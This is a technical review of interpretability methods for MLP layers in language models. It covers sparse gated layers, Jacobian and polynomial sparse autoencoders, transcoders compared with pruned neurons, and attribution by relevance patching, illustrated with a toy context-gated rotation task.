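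Four neurons are enough for the test task. Each gate reads c, and neuron i reads u_i and writes along column i of R. The output is c · Ru, with an FVU of 0 and a Jacobian alignment of 1. In the running example, with c = 1, the second neuron multiplies its gate of 1 by u_2 = −0.2 and writes the result along r_2. When c is 0, all four gates are zero, and the average number of nonzero units is 0.4, as for the bilinear solution. A second context with a different rotation would need four more neurons, whereas a Mixture of Decoders can't switch between two such rotations just by rescaling its outputs.

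### Performance and the missing activation function

Schug compared language models using sgatlin with models using two kinds of dense layer, a conventional mixture of experts and PEER. The models had up to 4 billion parameters and were trained at four compute budgets, from 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Schug reports that sgatlin improved perplexity across the budgets. The training settings came from a search on a dense gated model, so they weren't tuned to favour sgatlin.

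At matched compute, the sparse models can still have many more parameters, which take up memory even when inactive. Schug also cautions that equal operation counts don't mean equal training times, because current hardware is designed for dense computation. The experiments used a tiny fraction of the compute used for leading models, so the results don't show whether the advantage would last at that scale.

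At the largest budget, Schug modified a model with 1.2 billion parameters:

| Version of the layer | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear neurons | 18.19 |
| Linear neurons with PEER's router | 18.30 |
| Swish added to each neuron | 20.64 |
| GELU added to each neuron | 20.84 |
| ReLU added to each neuron | 21.09 |

Adding an activation function made the model clearly worse, from which Schug concludes that selecting neurons provides enough nonlinearity by itself. The ablation doesn't quite establish this, because the layer also multiplies each neuron's reading by an input-dependent gate. Setting all the selected gates to 1 would test selection alone.

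The test task suggests one reason an activation function could hurt. With ReLU, each entry of u would again need two neurons, one for each sign. When the number of active neurons is fixed, any of them that output zero take up places others could have used.

### Circuits in a small model

To study how the layer works, Schug trained a four-layer model on *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories. At each position, the gates determine which linear map the layer applies. Schug calls this map a circuit and compares circuits by the cosine similarity of their gates.

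In a two-dimensional plot of the second layer's circuits, different forms of "to be" grouped together, and characters' names appeared near pronouns. Schug also searched for the nearest neighbours of individual third-layer circuits. For "dog" in "big dog named Max", the ten nearest included circuits for "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse". For "wore", even the closest circuits were fairly distant and had no obvious connection.

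Some of this grouping may come from the inputs or from the router's design. Similar inputs tend to receive similar gates, so a search based on the layer's input vectors might find the same neighbours, but Schug doesn't report that comparison. Neurons that share a sub-key are also more likely to be active together, regardless of their function.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that the circuits matter. Schug collected facts from the stories, such as "The turtle was slow", and ran the model on "The turtle was". In some layers and positions, the gates were replaced with those from a prompt about a different noun. Let m be the model's preference for the original adjective over the other noun's adjective, measured as a difference in logits (the scores before the final softmax). The effect is

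(m_patched − m_original) / (m_other − m_original)

It is 0 if the new gates change nothing and 1 if they shift the preference as far as changing the whole prompt would. The effects were moderate, and larger at the noun than at "was". The second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but changing the gates in all layers had a much larger one, so several layers seem to work together to recall a fact. Schug suggests that other parts of the model, such as the token embeddings, may also store some of these simple associations.

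### Attribution with the routing fixed

An sgatlin neuron writes along a fixed direction, so it can be a node in an attribution graph without a separate SAE. If an earlier neuron j has activation a_j = g_j (w_j · x), its direct contribution to the reading of a later neuron i is

a_j (p_j · w_i)

This is the transcoder formula, and the weight p_j · w_i is the same for every prompt. When the later neuron's gate is fixed, the neuron's output is linear in these contributions. The MLP layers have no error term because the neurons are the model's own. However, the explanation applies only to models trained with sgatlin, so researchers can't use it for existing models with ordinary MLP layers.

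The gate needs its own explanation. If k_i is the direction along which the router reads the input to compute g_i, neuron j contributes

a_j (p_j · k_i)

to the gate. Explaining both readings of 128 active neurons takes 256 backward passes at each position in a layer, compared with 8,192 for a dense bilinear layer with 4,096 units. The readings then have to be multiplied. In the test task, the graph would show that the context supplied the gate and that u supplied the value it multiplied.

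Even this doesn't fully explain why a neuron was selected, because selection also depends on how its score compares with the others in its channel. A researcher could compare its score with that of the highest-scoring neuron that wasn't selected. The difference between the two scores is linear in the earlier activations, so the same method can trace it, but this explains only that one comparison.

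Boix-Adsera's replacements stay nonlinear even when the gates are fixed, because the experts and the dense MLP are small nonlinear networks. Each neuron can still be a node in a graph. The edges into its preactivation are linear, and it writes along a fixed direction, scaled by its gate if it is an expert. The replacement with 128 experts and 128 dense neurons has 256 nodes per token, half of them active on every token. The 2.3% of the variance that the replacement doesn't explain goes into the error term.

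### Whether people can read the router

A router can be useful without following a rule that people can describe. Balogh trained a simple gate to choose between an MLP layer and a linear approximation for each token. In GPT-2 Medium, the gate sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. But whether a token needed the MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles hardly predicted whether the same token needed it in another (correlation 0.04). Clustering the residual stream also didn't separate the tokens that needed the MLP from those that didn't.

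Routers for large experts are also hard to summarize. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied two language models with conventional experts, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would select it, then grouped those features by meaning. The features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with 16.6 expected by chance. Each expert therefore served many unrelated topics, although its features were somewhat more related than a random set.

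Descriptions based on these features still helped. Lasy and colleagues had a language model use them to predict which tokens an expert would process. The average score for gpt-oss-20b was 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on tokens alone. They argue that text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so unrelated topics have to share an expert. Less sharing should be necessary in a layer with 160,000 neurons, but they didn't test such a layer.

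Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) report a more encouraging result about the experts themselves in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They found that experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers, but still recommend treating an expert's label as tentative until researchers have tested it with interventions and unusual inputs.

The closest evidence on very small experts comes from *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which studies experts of rank 1, like Schug's neurons. Many had recognizable roles, identifiable from the words their output vectors promote. When the same token appeared in different contexts, 86% of the experts it used were different, so a list of tokens would describe the routing poorly. With a router based on cosine similarity, researchers could also read an expert's role from its routing vector. Linear routers, which Boix-Adsera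 and Schug use, allowed similar control over the model's output, but their routing vectors were harder to interpret.

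## Two-stage sparse replacements

A two-stage replacement first turns the layer's input into sparse features and then computes on those features. It can therefore detect a condition and its content separately before combining them, whereas a transcoder feature has to detect both with one threshold. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published results for a transcoder with two sparse hidden layers trained to map an MLP layer's input to its output. The closest evidence comes from SAEs placed around an MLP layer and from SAEs with polynomial decoders or deeper encoders.

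### Condition and content on the test task

On the test task, the first stage needs nine features. One equals the context c, and the others are ReLU(u_i) and ReLU(−u_i) for each entry of u. The second stage subtracts ReLU(−u_i) from ReLU(u_i) to recover u_i, multiplies it by c, and writes the product along r_i, column i of the rotation R. The output is c · Ru, with an FVU of 0 and a Jacobian alignment of 1. In the running example, the context feature is 1 and u_2 = −0.2, so ReLU(−u_2) is 0.2. The second stage recovers −0.2 and multiplies it by the context.

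This solution has a higher L0 than the others. One feature of each signed pair is active on almost every input, even when the context is off, so the first stage has an L0 of 4.1 and the products add 0.4. A two-stage layer needs fewer features than the ReLU transcoder when several contexts apply different maps to the same content. With 100 contexts, the ReLU transcoder needs 800 features, while the two-stage layer needs 108 features and 400 products. A researcher who understands the features can label each product by its factors.

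A second threshold is useful too. Let s be the sum of two whole numbers, and let the first stage compute ReLU(s − 4), ReLU(s − 5) and ReLU(s − 6). The second-stage feature

ReLU[ReLU(s − 4) − 2 ReLU(s − 5) + ReLU(s − 6)]

is 1 when s is 5 and 0 for every other whole number. No transcoder feature can do this.

### Jacobian SAEs

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson et al., 2025) keeps the original MLP layer and trains one SAE on its input and another on its output. Ordinary SAEs would give sparse features on both sides, but each output feature could still depend slightly on every active input feature. Jacobian SAEs (JSAEs) penalize these dependencies.

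If s_x is the sparse vector of input features, the output features are

s_y = e_y(MLP(d_x(τ_k(s_x))))

Here d_x is the input SAE's decoder, e_y is the output SAE's encoder, and τ_k is TopK. The Jacobian J of this map has one entry for each pair of an input feature and an output feature. Training minimizes

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ_ij |J_ij|

where the first two terms are the SAEs' mean squared reconstruction errors.

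With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, J would have about a trillion entries, but almost all of them are zero. An output feature outside the top k stays at zero under small changes, so its row of J is zero. The function τ_k makes the columns for inactive input features zero too. It leaves s_x unchanged, since only k entries are nonzero, but it blocks small changes to inactive input features. The input SAE could never produce such changes, because they would make more than k features active.

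What remains is a k×k block, or 1,024 entries when k is 32. For a plain MLP layer, the chain rule gives this block as

J_active = E_y W_2 diag(σ'(W_1 x̂ + b_1)) W_1 D_x

The rows of E_y are the encoder directions of the active output features, and the columns of D_x are the decoder directions of the active input features. On Pythia-70m, a pair of JSAEs took 72 minutes to train and one ordinary SAE took 33, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

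Suppose that, on the test task, the output SAE has two features for each direction r_i, one for each sign. When the context is on, five input features and four output features are active. Eight of the 20 entries in the block are nonzero, because each output feature depends only on the context and one signed part of u.

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. In layer 15 of the largest, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries, and with λ at about 0.5 the cross-entropy was only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs. Stronger penalties worsened reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE. JSAE features had about the same automated interpretability scores as ordinary SAE features.

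A penalty on the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries could reduce the number above a threshold just by shrinking every entry. Farnik and colleagues checked for this by comparing several norms of the Jacobian. Norms that depend on all the entries fell, while those dominated by the largest entries stayed roughly the same, so most of the change was a real increase in sparsity.

The Jacobians were also much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that training creates sparse structure. This comparison is less secure, because training might merely scale down the MLP's output, which would put more entries below a fixed threshold. A reader raised this objection in the discussion of a blog post about the work, also titled *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, and Farnik agreed that the comparison needed more data.

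### What near-linearity shows

Because a Jacobian describes only small changes, Farnik and colleagues also varied one input feature at a time over a wider range and plotted each output feature's response. Of 10,000 such response curves, 88% were linear, 10% were flat up to a threshold and linear above it, and 2% were neither. In a larger test, they subtracted 1 from an input feature's activation (the median activation is 2.5). The Jacobian predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of 10 million input-output pairs. In many of the exceptions, the change pushed a feature below a threshold.

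These results support using the Jacobian to find connections, but they don't show that the whole map is linear. The product c·u_i is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, so it would pass both tests perfectly. The tests also used random pairs of active features, most of which have near-zero Jacobian entries. A flat response is linear too, so the percentages are weaker evidence about the strong connections that a researcher would want to interpret.

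Those connections can be uninformative. One of the strongest in Pythia-410m links an input feature and an output feature that both activate on words such as "didn" and "couldn", just before "'t". That connection may show only that the layer passes the concept on. Farnik and colleagues found the strongest pairs generally interpretable, but they consider proper interpretation a subtle problem and leave it to future work.

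An independent test found that JSAEs had a modest advantage over ordinary TopK SAEs. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) ranked the connections between two SAEs by importance, removed progressively more of them, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A pair of SAEs scores well if a few connections are enough to preserve the predictions. Across the MLP layers of a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, JSAEs scored 8.5% better overall. They scored 24.5% and 9.6% better in the middle two layers but 14% worse in the last. They also scored much worse in the first layer, but the scores there were too small to matter and the penalty was probably poorly tuned.

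The closed-form Jacobian covers only plain MLP layers, but most recent models use gated ones. Farnik and colleagues expect extending it to gated layers to be easy. Normalization is harder to include because it makes every entry of the vector depend on every other. To handle a block that includes normalization, Fillingham and colleagues had to replace it with a function that acts on each entry separately.

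### Features that multiply in the decoder

In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues keep an ordinary sparse encoder and let its features multiply together in the decoder. Their example is "Starbucks", which means more than "star" plus "coffee". A linear decoder has to give the name its own feature or represent it as a sum of the features for the two words.

If z is the vector of sparse features, the decoder computes

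x̂ = b + C_1(Uᵀz) + λ_2 C_2(U_2ᵀz)² + λ_3 C_3(U_3ᵀz)³

with the powers taken entry by entry. U forms weighted sums of the features, and U_2 and U_3 consist of its first few columns, typically 64. Multiplying out the quadratic term gives features i and j the joint contribution

2λ_2 z_i z_j Σ_r U_ir U_jr c_r

where c_r is column r of C_2. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so storing a separate vector for each would be impractical. Sharing the 64 sums adds only about 3% to the parameters of an SAE for GPT-2 small.

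Training keeps the columns of U perpendicular, so on the test task the quadratic term can't form all four products from the nine features above. To form c·u_i from squares, the decoder needs the directions c + u_i and c − u_i, and the directions for different products aren't perpendicular because they all include the context feature c. The quadratic term can form all four products if the first stage has four copies of the context feature, one for each product.

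Koromilas and colleagues trained the design on the residual streams of four models, with three sparsity rules and 64 active features. They measured how well the single best feature for each of several text-classification tasks identified the correct class. With TopK, the results were:

| Model | Squared error, SAE | Squared error, PolySAE | Classification F1, SAE | Classification F1, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
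| GPT-2 small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.03 | 0.04 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.23 | 0.23 | 75.9 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.59 | 1.65 | 67.7 | 68.4 |

Across all models and sparsity rules, the classification score rose by about 8 points on average. The reconstruction error rose in seven of the 12 comparisons and fell in three. Products therefore seem to change which features the encoder learns without making the reconstruction more accurate. The paper's ablation compares only polynomial decoders, so it doesn't separate the effect of the products from that of the perpendicular factors.

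Some of the learned products are meaningful. How strongly two features interacted was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how often they were active together, so the products don't just record common combinations. A language model rated 70,000 interacting pairs on how well they matched the concept the two features jointly implied, and 12% scored above 0.9.

The steering experiments are weaker evidence for the products because they don't use the quadratic or cubic terms. They add the linear decoder directions of two features, such as "Canada" and "oil", to GPT-2's residual stream and check whether a related term, such as "Keystone", becomes more likely. PolySAE's directions outperformed the ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts.

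*PolySAE* reconstructs its own input, so using it to replace an MLP layer would extend the published method. The encoder would read the layer's input, and the polynomial decoder would predict the layer's output. We can't infer from the published reconstruction errors how well this would work, because an SAE's target is assumed to be close to a sum of features, while an MLP's output may depend more heavily on products of its input features.

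### Deeper encoders

One reason to deepen the encoder is that a single linear map and a threshold may not be enough to identify which features are present. Features in superposition overlap, so an encoder that reads one direction also picks up others. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests this on synthetic vectors of eight numbers, each mixing three of 16 known sources. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units recovered the sources with a correlation about 0.1 higher than a standard SAE encoder did.

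*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an encoder that repeats one sparse step five times:

z_new = AbsTopK(S z_old + W(x − b))

AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values. The matrix S lets the current estimate of each feature adjust the others, for example by lowering a feature that was active only because it overlaps with another. This separates features already in the input, but it doesn't combine a condition with its content, which the second stage is meant to do on the test task.

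In *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, Abraham placed a sparse layer between ordinary dense layers. On the residual stream of GPT-2 small, these deep SAEs had lower error than standard ones at the same sparsity, and their features scored at least as high on automated interpretability tests. However, the deeper SAEs had more dead features, which never activate. Abraham cautions that this may have affected the scores.

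Logan Riggs objected that the dense layers make circuits harder to trace, because features combine nonlinearly on the way in and out. Abraham's simplest deep SAE has three nonlinearities, compared with one in a standard SAE. Abraham accepted that the design might mean giving up detailed circuit analysis, but suggested that more meaningful features could be worth the loss. That would be a poor trade for a replacement layer, whose purpose is to make circuits traceable.

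Another commenter on the post instead stacked sparse layers on one MLP layer of an 8-million-parameter model. Going from one TopK layer to five cut what is presumably the unexplained variance by 84%. It is unclear from the comment whether the layers reconstructed a vector or predicted the MLP's output from its input. The commenter also reported similar gains from making a single layer five times as wide with five times as many active features, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer depth.

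### Sparse connections across a whole model

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* tries to sparsify the connections throughout Pythia-70m, a six-layer model. A learned binary mask connects each feature to only a few earlier features. These connections are the same on every prompt, whereas a JSAE's strong connections can differ from token to token. The masked features form an almost independent model that takes only attention patterns and normalization factors from the original.

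The results were inconclusive. Allowing more connections reduced the FVU, but it stayed high even with no mask. The masked model leaves out the error terms, so inaccuracies in early layers corrupt the inputs of later ones. Many features died during training, which also happened with ordinary dictionaries but was worse in the masked model. Memory was another obstacle, since the number of mask entries grows with the square of both the dictionary's width and the number of layers.

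Sparse connections also did not produce the simplest description. One feature, which activates on capitalized words after "of", had 169 incoming connections, most of them from features for "of" in different contexts. A single feature for "of" would have been better. The author doubts that the learned connections give much more insight than the largest weights between ordinary SAE features, but attributes this to practical problems and still considers the approach worth pursuing.

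### Attribution through an intermediate stage

If both stages use thresholds, attribution is linear within each stage. Edges from earlier layers into first-stage features have fixed weights, as in a transcoder, and so do edges from first-stage to second-stage features. But an earlier layer's effect on a second-stage feature passes through the first stage's thresholds, so it is linear only if we freeze the set of active first-stage features.

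The computation remains manageable. With 940 source features, as in the earlier examples, and 47 active features in each stage, the second stage adds only 2,209 edges to the 44,180 incoming edges of a transcoder with 47 active features. The number of backward passes doubles from 47 to 94. But the number of paths grows from 44,180 to about 2.1 million, because each source can reach each second-stage feature through any of the 47 first-stage features. A researcher can read the edges one stage at a time, but summarizing how a source affects the layer's output requires adding up many paths.

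Products bring back pairwise attribution, though with fewer terms than in a dense bilinear transcoder. With 64 active first-stage features, a quadratic decoder has 2,080 pair terms for each output direction, and a cubic one adds 45,760 triples. These counts depend on how many first-stage features are active, not on how many earlier features feed into them.

JSAEs have only local edges. Each edge is a Jacobian entry multiplied by the input feature's activation. The entry can change with the prompt because it depends on the slopes of the MLP's neurons. For a product such as c·u_2, these edges sum to twice the output. Fillingham and colleagues use integrated gradients, which correct the total by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. With a baseline of zero, the context c and u_2 each receive half of the output, as when we average the two frozen graphs of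 a bilinear layer.

The error term also changes, because a JSAE keeps the original MLP. It has no error from imitating the layer, but both SAEs have reconstruction errors, which can matter a great deal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier method that also uses SAE features as nodes and estimates their effects with linear approximations. Removing that method's error nodes severely disrupted the model.

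### Room for a different mechanism

Extra depth also makes it harder to tell whether a replacement works the way the original layer does. Olah's toy model showed that even a standard transcoder can memorize, but Olah argues that its single nonlinearity limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the original, because it has to match the model's true state after every nonlinear step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after each operation, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. A second stage adds an operation whose result has no corresponding state in the original model to match.

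In the test task, one two-stage layer could multiply u by the context c and then rotate the result, while another could rotate u first and then multiply by c. Both compute c · Ru on every input, so their outputs and Jacobians are identical, and no test of accuracy or alignment could distinguish them. But their intermediate features differ, so explanations based on those features would differ too.

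*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, some nonlinear map can perfectly align any algorithm with any deep network. In its experiments, learned maps aligned algorithms almost perfectly even with randomly initialized networks. A sparse two-stage layer is far more constrained than these maps, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but each added nonlinearity weakens the constraints that keep arbitrary explanations from fitting.

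An ordinary MLP layer has only one nonlinear step, so using two in its replacement needs some justification. The best justification is that the first stage only identifies features that earlier layers have already computed, and the second imitates the MLP. Training can encourage this division by requiring the first stage to reconstruct the layer's input, as the input SAE does in a JSAE. The sparsely connected transcoders have a similar safeguard, in which training also runs each dictionary on the original model's activations and penalizes differences between the two sets of results. With a reconstruction requirement, researchers can check the first stage against the layer's actual input, but whatever that stage fails to reconstruct becomes an additional error term.

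## The model's own neurons with learned corrections

A replacement layer with extra stages may compute the right output in a different way from the original layer. Keeping the layer's own neurons reduces this risk. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep only the most active neurons on each token and train small corrections to compensate for the rest. These corrected neurons reproduce the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder does but change the model's predictions less, which shows that a lower reconstruction error does not always preserve predictions better.

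### A gated neuron as two features

A gated neuron has the activation σ(g_i) u_i, where g_i = G_i · x and u_i = U_i · x are its two readings of the input. When g_i is large and positive, the usual choices of σ return almost exactly g_i, so the activation is close to the product g_i u_i. Its gradient is then

∇a_i ≈ u_i G_i + g_i U_i

If the two readings are about equal, the gradient points along U_i + G_i. If they are similar in size but u_i is negative, the gradient points along U_i − G_i and the activation is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore split each neuron into two features, one for each sign of its activation. The features' encoders are U_i + G_i and U_i − G_i, which are rows of W_up ± W_gate, and their output directions are w_i and −w_i.

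The approximation is meant for strong activations. When highly active, 300 neurons sampled from three layers of Gemma 3 4B responded on average along roughly the predicted directions. For weak activations, σ is curved and the two readings can differ greatly in size, so a single direction describes the neuron less well.

A gated layer with ReLU as σ can solve the test task with four neurons. Neuron i gates u_i with the context c and writes along r_i, column i of the rotation R. Its activation is c · u_i, so the layer outputs c · Ru. Splitting the neurons by sign gives eight features, with encoders along c + u_i and, apart from an overall sign, c − u_i. The eight-feature ReLU transcoder described earlier has the same encoder and decoder directions. A transcoder trained on this layer could therefore look like a new dictionary while copying the original neurons.

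### Pruning the layer and correcting it

Shabalin and Piotrowski make the layer sparse by keeping only the k largest-magnitude activations on each token, with k between 32 and 128. On the test task with k = 2 and u = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8), the pruned layer returns (0, 0.5, −0.8, 0) instead of (0.2, 0.5, −0.8, 0.1). If the entries of u are uniformly distributed, the pruned layer's FVU is 0.2, the same as for a transcoder with two active features.

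In real models, pruning alone gives a poor reconstruction. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping only the ten most active neurons in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B explained 16% of the variance in the layer's output, while a transcoder explained 64%. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that pruned neurons had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1, which is worse than always returning the average output. They suspect the cause is an extra normalization step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP layer.

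Their first correction passes the pruned output y through a trained linear map:

ŷ = W_recon y + b

This map adds no nonlinearity. Each neuron still writes along a fixed direction, now W_recon w_i instead of w_i. The map has as many weights as the linear path of a skip transcoder, and far fewer than a transcoder's dictionary has.

The second correction adds a skip connection from the layer's input:

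ŷ = W_recon y + W_skip x + b

The third also gives each neuron a rank-1 term that its activation switches on, with separate vectors for positive and negative activations. This resembles a MOLT whose transforms all have rank 1.

On Gemma 3 4B, the linear map alone brought KL divergence below that of transcoders. Adding the skip connection and the rank-1 terms closed some of the gap in FVU but didn't improve KL divergence. Other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models showed a similar pattern. Across models, the transcoders' FVU generally fell between that of neurons with only the linear map and neurons with both the linear map and the skip connection, but the transcoders had a much higher KL divergence than either.

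Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the corrections partly to minimize KL divergence, and they don't report giving the transcoders the same extra training, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from this objective. This problem doesn't affect the comparison among the three corrections, which all had the same objective. The more complex corrections still improved only FVU.

The corrections can restore only what can be predicted linearly from the kept neurons or the input. On the test task, the two missing entries of u are uncorrelated with the two that remain, so the best linear map is the identity. Adding the skip connection lowers the FVU only from 0.2 to 0.196.

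### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have cosine similarities above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. They looked for such features in 13 public transcoders. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, neuron features made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 1B, the figures were 6% and 58%. This difference is partly because the larger model has more neurons to copy while the dictionary stays the same size. Neuron features are usually less common in early layers.

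The neuron features are more selective than the neurons they copy. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical feature was active about a third as often as its original neuron ranked among the 32 most active neurons.

Neuron features also account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the original Jacobian. On Gemma 3 4B, neuron features alone matched the full transcoder's alignment of about 0.3, while the other features alone scored about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that even a feature built from many neurons should improve the alignment if it models something the layer computes. But Olah's doubts about Jacobian matching apply here too. A feature that represents a concept spread thinly over many neurons could be a useful description and still match the Jacobian poorly. The test also covers only small changes in the input.

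Training the same transcoder twice with different random starting weights provides a second line of evidence, because a feature that reflects something real in the layer should appear both times. In TopK transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 features recurred, of which 7,600 were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 recurred, and slightly under half were neuron features. Widening the dictionary thirtyfold only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features. For comparison, the original layer has 20,480 neuron halves.

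By contrast, in JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features, about 67,000 features recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features had no close match among the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these features represent. The result weakens their broader claim that only neuron features correspond consistently to something in the MLP.

Starting weights may also explain some of the instability in TopK transcoders. After training, the encoders of features that didn't match neurons still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most active features had moved well away from their starting directions. Some unstable features may therefore be poorly trained, and their instability doesn't show that the layer has no further structure to find.

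### The arithmetic neurons again

The addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B is partly known, so it can serve as a test. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified write into a 16-dimensional space and respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting these neurons to zero reduced addition accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected transcoder features by the share of each decoder direction that lies in the 16-dimensional space. They found 87 of these features in the wider of the two public dictionaries they tested.

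Of these, 63 closely matched the decoders of the addition neurons, and their responses to pairs of numbers had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of the neurons they matched. The other 24 matched less well, and only ten of them were active on addition prompts. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this group as an artifact of incomplete training, because removing it alone had no noticeable effect.

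However, when they removed only the 63 close matches, accuracy was 75.2%, compared with the 30.6% mentioned earlier for removing all 87 features. The 24 weaker matches therefore make a large difference once the close matches are gone, perhaps because they carry some of the same information. The transcoder has copied much of the neurons' mechanism but spread part of it over features that match the neurons less closely.

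### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders are better than neurons at representing narrow concepts. In the earlier single-unit classification tests, neurons beat transcoders on most tasks, but transcoders were consistently better at detecting pairs of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski followed this up with 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they found the unit in the first six layers that detected it best, then looked at the text that activated this unit most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, this text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder and in none for the neurons.

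This advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained to also work with only part of its dictionary, and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder. The two were about equally accurate as classifiers, so a good classification score is weak evidence that a unit represents the pair.

Neurons also have less consistent meanings when they are weakly active. In one test, a language model saw ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to decide which unit a further text belonged to. Neurons and transcoder features scored similarly when the texts came from each unit's strongest activations, but neurons did noticeably worse when the texts covered the full range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't run a systematic evaluation with people.

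Ye and colleagues report on 50 units of each kind. Of these, 16 transcoder features responded to a recognizable concept, compared with six ordinary neurons and nine neurons in the pruned layer. They describe these numbers as similar. The sample is small, but the result gives some support to the transcoder.

In one example from Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features seem to combine several ambiguous neurons into more specific units. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, but none is specific to red. One also responds to words like "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder has two features whose strongest activations are all on "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski approximated each feature's decoder as a weighted sum of four neurons' decoders, with cosine similarities of 0.85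 and 0.78, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for the closest single neuron.

Some transcoders also produce more complete attribution graphs. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, although TopK transcoders didn't.

### Mixture-of-experts models

All 13 transcoders imitate dense models, in which every neuron is available on every token. Many recent open models instead have a conventional mixture of experts in each MLP layer, which gives them many more neurons. Each MLP layer in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons. Copying both halves of every neuron would take 263,168 features, slightly more than the 262,144 in a typical large transcoder. A transcoder of that size that copied neurons perfectly would therefore have no features left for anything new.

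Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders on one of these layers, and the transcoders copied far fewer neurons than this. The standard version represented only 25.6% of the neurons, and starting the encoders at the neurons' own directions raised this to 44.0%. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against using transcoders less than four times as wide as the original layer, which in practice excludes most mixture-of-experts models.

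Neurons in these models may also be more specific. In the word-pair test, the text that most strongly activated the best neuron contained the pair in 20.1% of cases for Gemma 4 26B-A4B and in none for the dense Gemma 3 4B.

The evidence on circuits is more tentative. Shabalin and Piotrowski built neuron graphs for 23 short prompts on the Gemma 4 model, which has 128 selectable experts per layer and one shared expert that is always active. One or two of the selected experts usually had most of that group's influence. But in most layers the shared expert had more influence than all the selected experts combined, and its neurons were largely polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski can't tell whether the selected experts matter less in those layers or the graphs underestimate them.

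### Attribution through neurons

An attribution graph built from neurons needs a rule for tracing contributions back through each neuron. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, propose fixing each nonlinearity at its current ratio of output to input. For the Swish gate, g · sigmoid(g), this ratio is sigmoid(g). Holding it constant turns the neuron into a scaled product:

a_i = s_i g_i u_i, where s_i = sigmoid(g_i)

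Relevance patching (RelP) also fixes attention weights and normalization denominators, as transcoder graphs do. Multiplying each input by the product's gradient would count the activation twice, once through each reading, so RelP halves the result. A source that adds δg to g_i and δu to u_i receives

½ s_i (u_i δg + g_i δu)

In a layer without biases, the contributions sum exactly to the neuron's activation. One backward pass per target computes them all.

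On the test task, RelP assigns half of each neuron's activation to the context and half to u_i, just as averaging the two frozen graphs of a bilinear layer does.

The weight of a RelP edge into neuron i depends on s_i, g_i and u_i, which all change from prompt to prompt, whereas a direct edge between transcoder features has a fixed weight. An earlier neuron j has fixed weights to neuron i's two readings, w_j · G_i and w_j · U_i, but showing them separately in the graph would require a multiplication at every neuron. RelP makes the graph linear for one prompt, but the graph doesn't show how the fixed ratio arose or how it would change on another input.

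RelP guarantees that the contributions add up, so their totals aren't evidence that the individual edges are right. Interventions are a better test. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activations with those from another prompt and measures the effect. For whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated at 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for scores based on ordinary gradients. The test did not cover individual neurons.

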